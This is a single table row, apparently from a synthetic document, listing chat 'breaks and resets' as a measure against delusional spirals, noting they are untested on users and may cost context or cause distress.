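| Breaks and resets | Shorter delusional spirals | No test on users | Lost context, and possible distress |
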